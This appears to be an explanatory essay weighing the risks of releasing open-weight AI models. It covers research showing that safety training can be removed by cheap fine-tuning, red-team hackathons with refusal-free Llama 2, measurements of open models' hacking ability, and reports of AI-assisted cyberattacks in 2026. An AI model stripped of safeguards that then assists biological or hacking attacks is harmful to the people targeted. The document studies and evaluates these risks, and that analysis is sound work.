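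Meta did acknowledge this time that a downloaded model has to be safe on its own. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, which should make the model more robust against misuse "without system guardrails", according to the notes published with it. Meta also advised developers to add their own guardrails, and it reported strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured. In the same announcement, it invited developers to tune the model further and recommended software for doing so, but gave no test results for retrained copies.

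## Have the safeguards proved removable, and has open release caused harm?

Since 2023, outside researchers have tested retrained copies of open models and shown fairly conclusively that users can remove the safeguards. This does not show that anyone has been harmed as a result, because a criminal may learn nothing new even from a model that answers every request.

### What the refusals were hiding

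Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that, for less than $200, they had reduced the largest Llama 2 chat model's refusal rate to about 1% on two tests while keeping its general abilities intact. By 2024 they described the misuse risks of existing models, which included Llama 2, as "limited", though they expected later models to be much more dangerous.

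How much the refusals matter depends on what information the model can provide. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by multiplying the share of dangerous requests that a model complies with by its score on a multiple-choice exam in related but mostly harmless science. They used that exam as a stand-in because a public exam in real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard. The "safety gap" is the difference in this product between the published model and the same model without its safeguards.

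They applied this to Meta's Llama 3 family, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. On the biology exam the smallest model scored about 55% and the largest about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed the scores. Most of the published versions complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. If we assume 95% compliance for both the smallest and the largest model, multiplying compliance by exam score gives about 0.52 and 0.81. For most of the published versions, the product stayed below 0.05 regardless of size. A developer who tested only those versions would have seen almost no difference in danger between a small model and one 400 times as large.

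Random guessing among four answers scores 25%, so these figures make the small models look more dangerous than they are. Passing an exam is also much easier than helping somebody through a failed experiment, and Dombrowski and colleagues accept that their measure may overestimate what the models could do. They found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models but tested no other families. The results show that testing a model with its refusals in place is misleading, but not how many people a model without them could help.

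By 2024 researchers had proposed at least two safeguards meant to survive retraining, but later tests showed them to be "relatively brittle", in the words of Dombrowski and colleagues. Filtering the training text has worked better. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material relevant to biological threats from training text, then trained models from scratch on the filtered text. The models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing material and did no worse on unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt, so the protection is weaker when a model can search the web.

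Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A model can be a good general assistant without knowing much about dangerous viruses, but it can hardly be a good programmer without understanding how programs fail, and hackers need that same knowledge. Lermen and colleagues raised the same objection to filtering in general, arguing that it does little about knowledge with both good and bad uses.

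Some developers release models with so few safeguards that removing them is almost unnecessary. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open model at the time. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was set in offensive hacking or in biology with possible military uses. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, gave a slightly more favourable assessment. It found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did and would help build tools for breaking into software, but that it seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models. Z.ai then held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, to finish safety work, Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals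 Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

### How to count the harm

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. In an invented example, 200 people a year attempt a certain crime. With web search alone, 2% of them succeed, resulting in four crimes. With an open model as well, 3% succeed, resulting in six. The model's marginal risk is two crimes a year, even though all six criminals used it. If a closed model would have raised the success rate to 2.8% anyway, the open release adds 0.4 crimes a year.

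The release may also change how many people try. In general,

extra harm = (N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀) × H,

where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, H is the harm a success does, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the world with the release and the world without it. If the model makes attempts so cheap that 1,000 people try instead of 200, then at the old success rate of 2% there are 20 crimes instead of four, although nobody has become any better at committing them.

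Most of the argument about Llama 2 concerned p, and usually people had only one of the two values they needed.

### Anthrax in the Senate

In September 2023 most of the US Senate attended a closed forum on AI with about two dozen technology leaders. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told them that engineers had taken Llama 2 for a "test drive" and that after some prompting it had given detailed instructions for making anthrax. Mark Zuckerberg answered that anyone could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris said they could not, and that the model gave much more detail. One senator who attended recalled the exchange as one of the only moments that made people sit up.

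Zuckerberg was claiming that Llama 2 added no marginal risk, meaning that p was the same with or without it. This was the right kind of answer, but neither man offered a comparison that would have settled the matter. The public also didn't learn whether the instructions were correct, and someone who isn't a microbiologist may not be able to tell a useful answer from one that is only frightening. There is some reason to doubt that they were correct, because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told Congress that the AI tools of the time could fill in some of the difficult steps only "incompletely and unreliably", and Anthropic's own models were considerably stronger than Llama 2.

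Zuckerberg's reply has a weakness too, because information that can in principle be found is not equally available to everyone. A model that collects it from many places and answers follow-up questions might help someone who would otherwise have given up. Finding out whether it does requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

### The hackathon and the evidence review

Anjali Gopal, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT went further than Harris in 2023, but they did not make that comparison either. They held a hackathon in which participants pretended to want a pandemic virus and questioned two versions of Llama 2, one with its refusals and one without. The first mostly refused to help, while the second gave some participants nearly all the key information they wanted.

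That is good evidence that removing the refusals affects what the model will say, but it is little evidence about marginal risk, because no group of participants worked with web search alone. In terms of the invented example, the hackathon gives us something like the 3% but not the 2%. Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, who wrote Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, pointed out that what the participants found was widely available online, including on Wikipedia.

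They preferred a later study by the research organisation RAND, which did have a control group. In a simulated exercise, people with access to language models did no better at preparing a biological attack than people who had only the internet. This is stronger evidence than the hackathon or the anthrax story, and it favours Meta. But an exercise like this can miss a small effect. Researchers would need about 3,800 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 2% to 3%. A difference too small to detect is probably too small to worry about for most crimes, but it may matter for a pandemic because H is so large.

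The evidence review that Narayanan and Kapoor describe grew out of a workshop Princeton and Stanford held in autumn 2023. Its mild assessment of language models is roughly what one would expect if the models of the time were weak, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommended continuing to re-evaluate the risks. The review supports Meta's decision to release Llama 2 much more strongly than it supports a general policy of releasing all future models.

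They made an exception for image and voice generators. People have widely used offshoots of the open image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. The fake pictures of Taylor Swift that Piper had mentioned came from a closed Microsoft model, which Microsoft quickly fixed. Nobody could fix the copies of Stable Diffusion, so the marginal risk is plain: abusers can keep using the open model after the closed one stops working for them. This is the clearest case of harm from an open release, and it happened as Piper's argument would predict, though not with a language model. Narayanan and Kapoor would still rather act against the sites that distribute the pictures than against the release of models.

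Narayanan has argued that the hard part of disinformation is spreading it. Someone with forty followers who can suddenly produce a thousand fake news articles a day still has forty followers. This seems right to me about propaganda, which was never limited by a shortage of writers, and it explains why producing far more text need not mislead many more people.

 It is less reassuring about fraud, since a scam email needs only one reader and the swindler already has the address.

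### The attacks of autumn 2026

For most of 2026, the evidence on hacking looked much like the evidence on biology, with alarming tests but little visible harm. As late as 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were finding and fixing flaws at record speed, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

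Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), NCSC officials said attackers were combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. The effects of the attacks ranged from outages to intruders taking over systems. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said some attackers used older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards "are easy to overcome".

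The NCSC also said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attacks are easy to detect for now, because the software makes so much noise when it searches. But the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, which in the formula above is mainly a rise in N. A clinic that left an old server unpatched for years may have been safe only because no human attacker had bothered to look.

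This is the best evidence so far that open language models contribute to real harm, but it doesn't establish their marginal risk. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models, how many bought access to closed ones, or what those using open models would have done without them. Some would surely have gone to the resellers, but that route is less dependable because the developer of a closed model can shut down a reseller's accounts.

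Nathan Lambert, who builds and defends open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, had leaked in April. He expected attacks to grow faster but no "step change in risk". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October after a wave of serious software flaws came to light, he largely stood by this but wrote that he was "nervous about it". The NCSC's later account fits his prediction reasonably well, though organisations were still attacked.

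### A lag of a few months

Nick Clegg's defense of open release, that Meta's models were "quite stupid", could stop holding as open models improve. How soon that happens depends on how far they are behind closed models.

| Who measured | When | What they compared | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | mid-2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
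| Raschka | December 2026 | overall ability | about 3 months |

The hacking figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Raschka (2026) calculated the overall figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The sources used different tests, so the table doesn't show a trend, but AISI's earlier measurements do. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

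With a lag this short, anyone who argues that open models are too weak to matter has to be confident that the best closed models are harmless too, or will have to withdraw the claim within months of the first dangerous one. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. Epoch AI's October measurement put the best open model six to seven months behind, level with the closed models of mid-March to mid-April, so by October it was close to the hacking ability of those two. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 had reached it.

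However, an average can hide a large difference in the most serious abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint American and British test of Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, on 41 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target's machine. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

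That was in July. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, so the attacks depended on that delay. Lambert replies that a working attack is only one step, since a criminal must still get people to visit the malicious website. He is right, but criminals have long known how to do that.

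A short lag also makes any single release matter less. If Meta had not released Muse Spark Open, an attacker could have downloaded a Chinese model instead, so Meta's release adds only the risk its model poses beyond what the Chinese models already pose. Every developer can make the same argument, so it works better as a defence of one company's release than of open release in general.

### Open models in defence

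AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders, much as Scott Alexander does. Supporters of open models reply that defenders need open models too. The NCSC has said that capable open models probably make it easier to build tools for both defence and attack.

This benefit, like the harm, can be judged by how much open models add to what people already have. Law-abiding defenders can usually buy access to a closed model, which is usually better. But a hospital may be unable to send confidential records or code to an outside company, and it can run an open model on its own machines. Open models are also cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lower price would matter both to a small firm that wants to check its own network every night and to a criminal.

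In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that the evidence on cybersecurity favoured defenders. By September 2026 the NCSC's Dave Chismon was more pessimistic. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his view that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses very little if their AI agent crashes a stranger's server, but if a hospital lets an agent repair its systems unsupervised, the agent may switch off the ward's computers.
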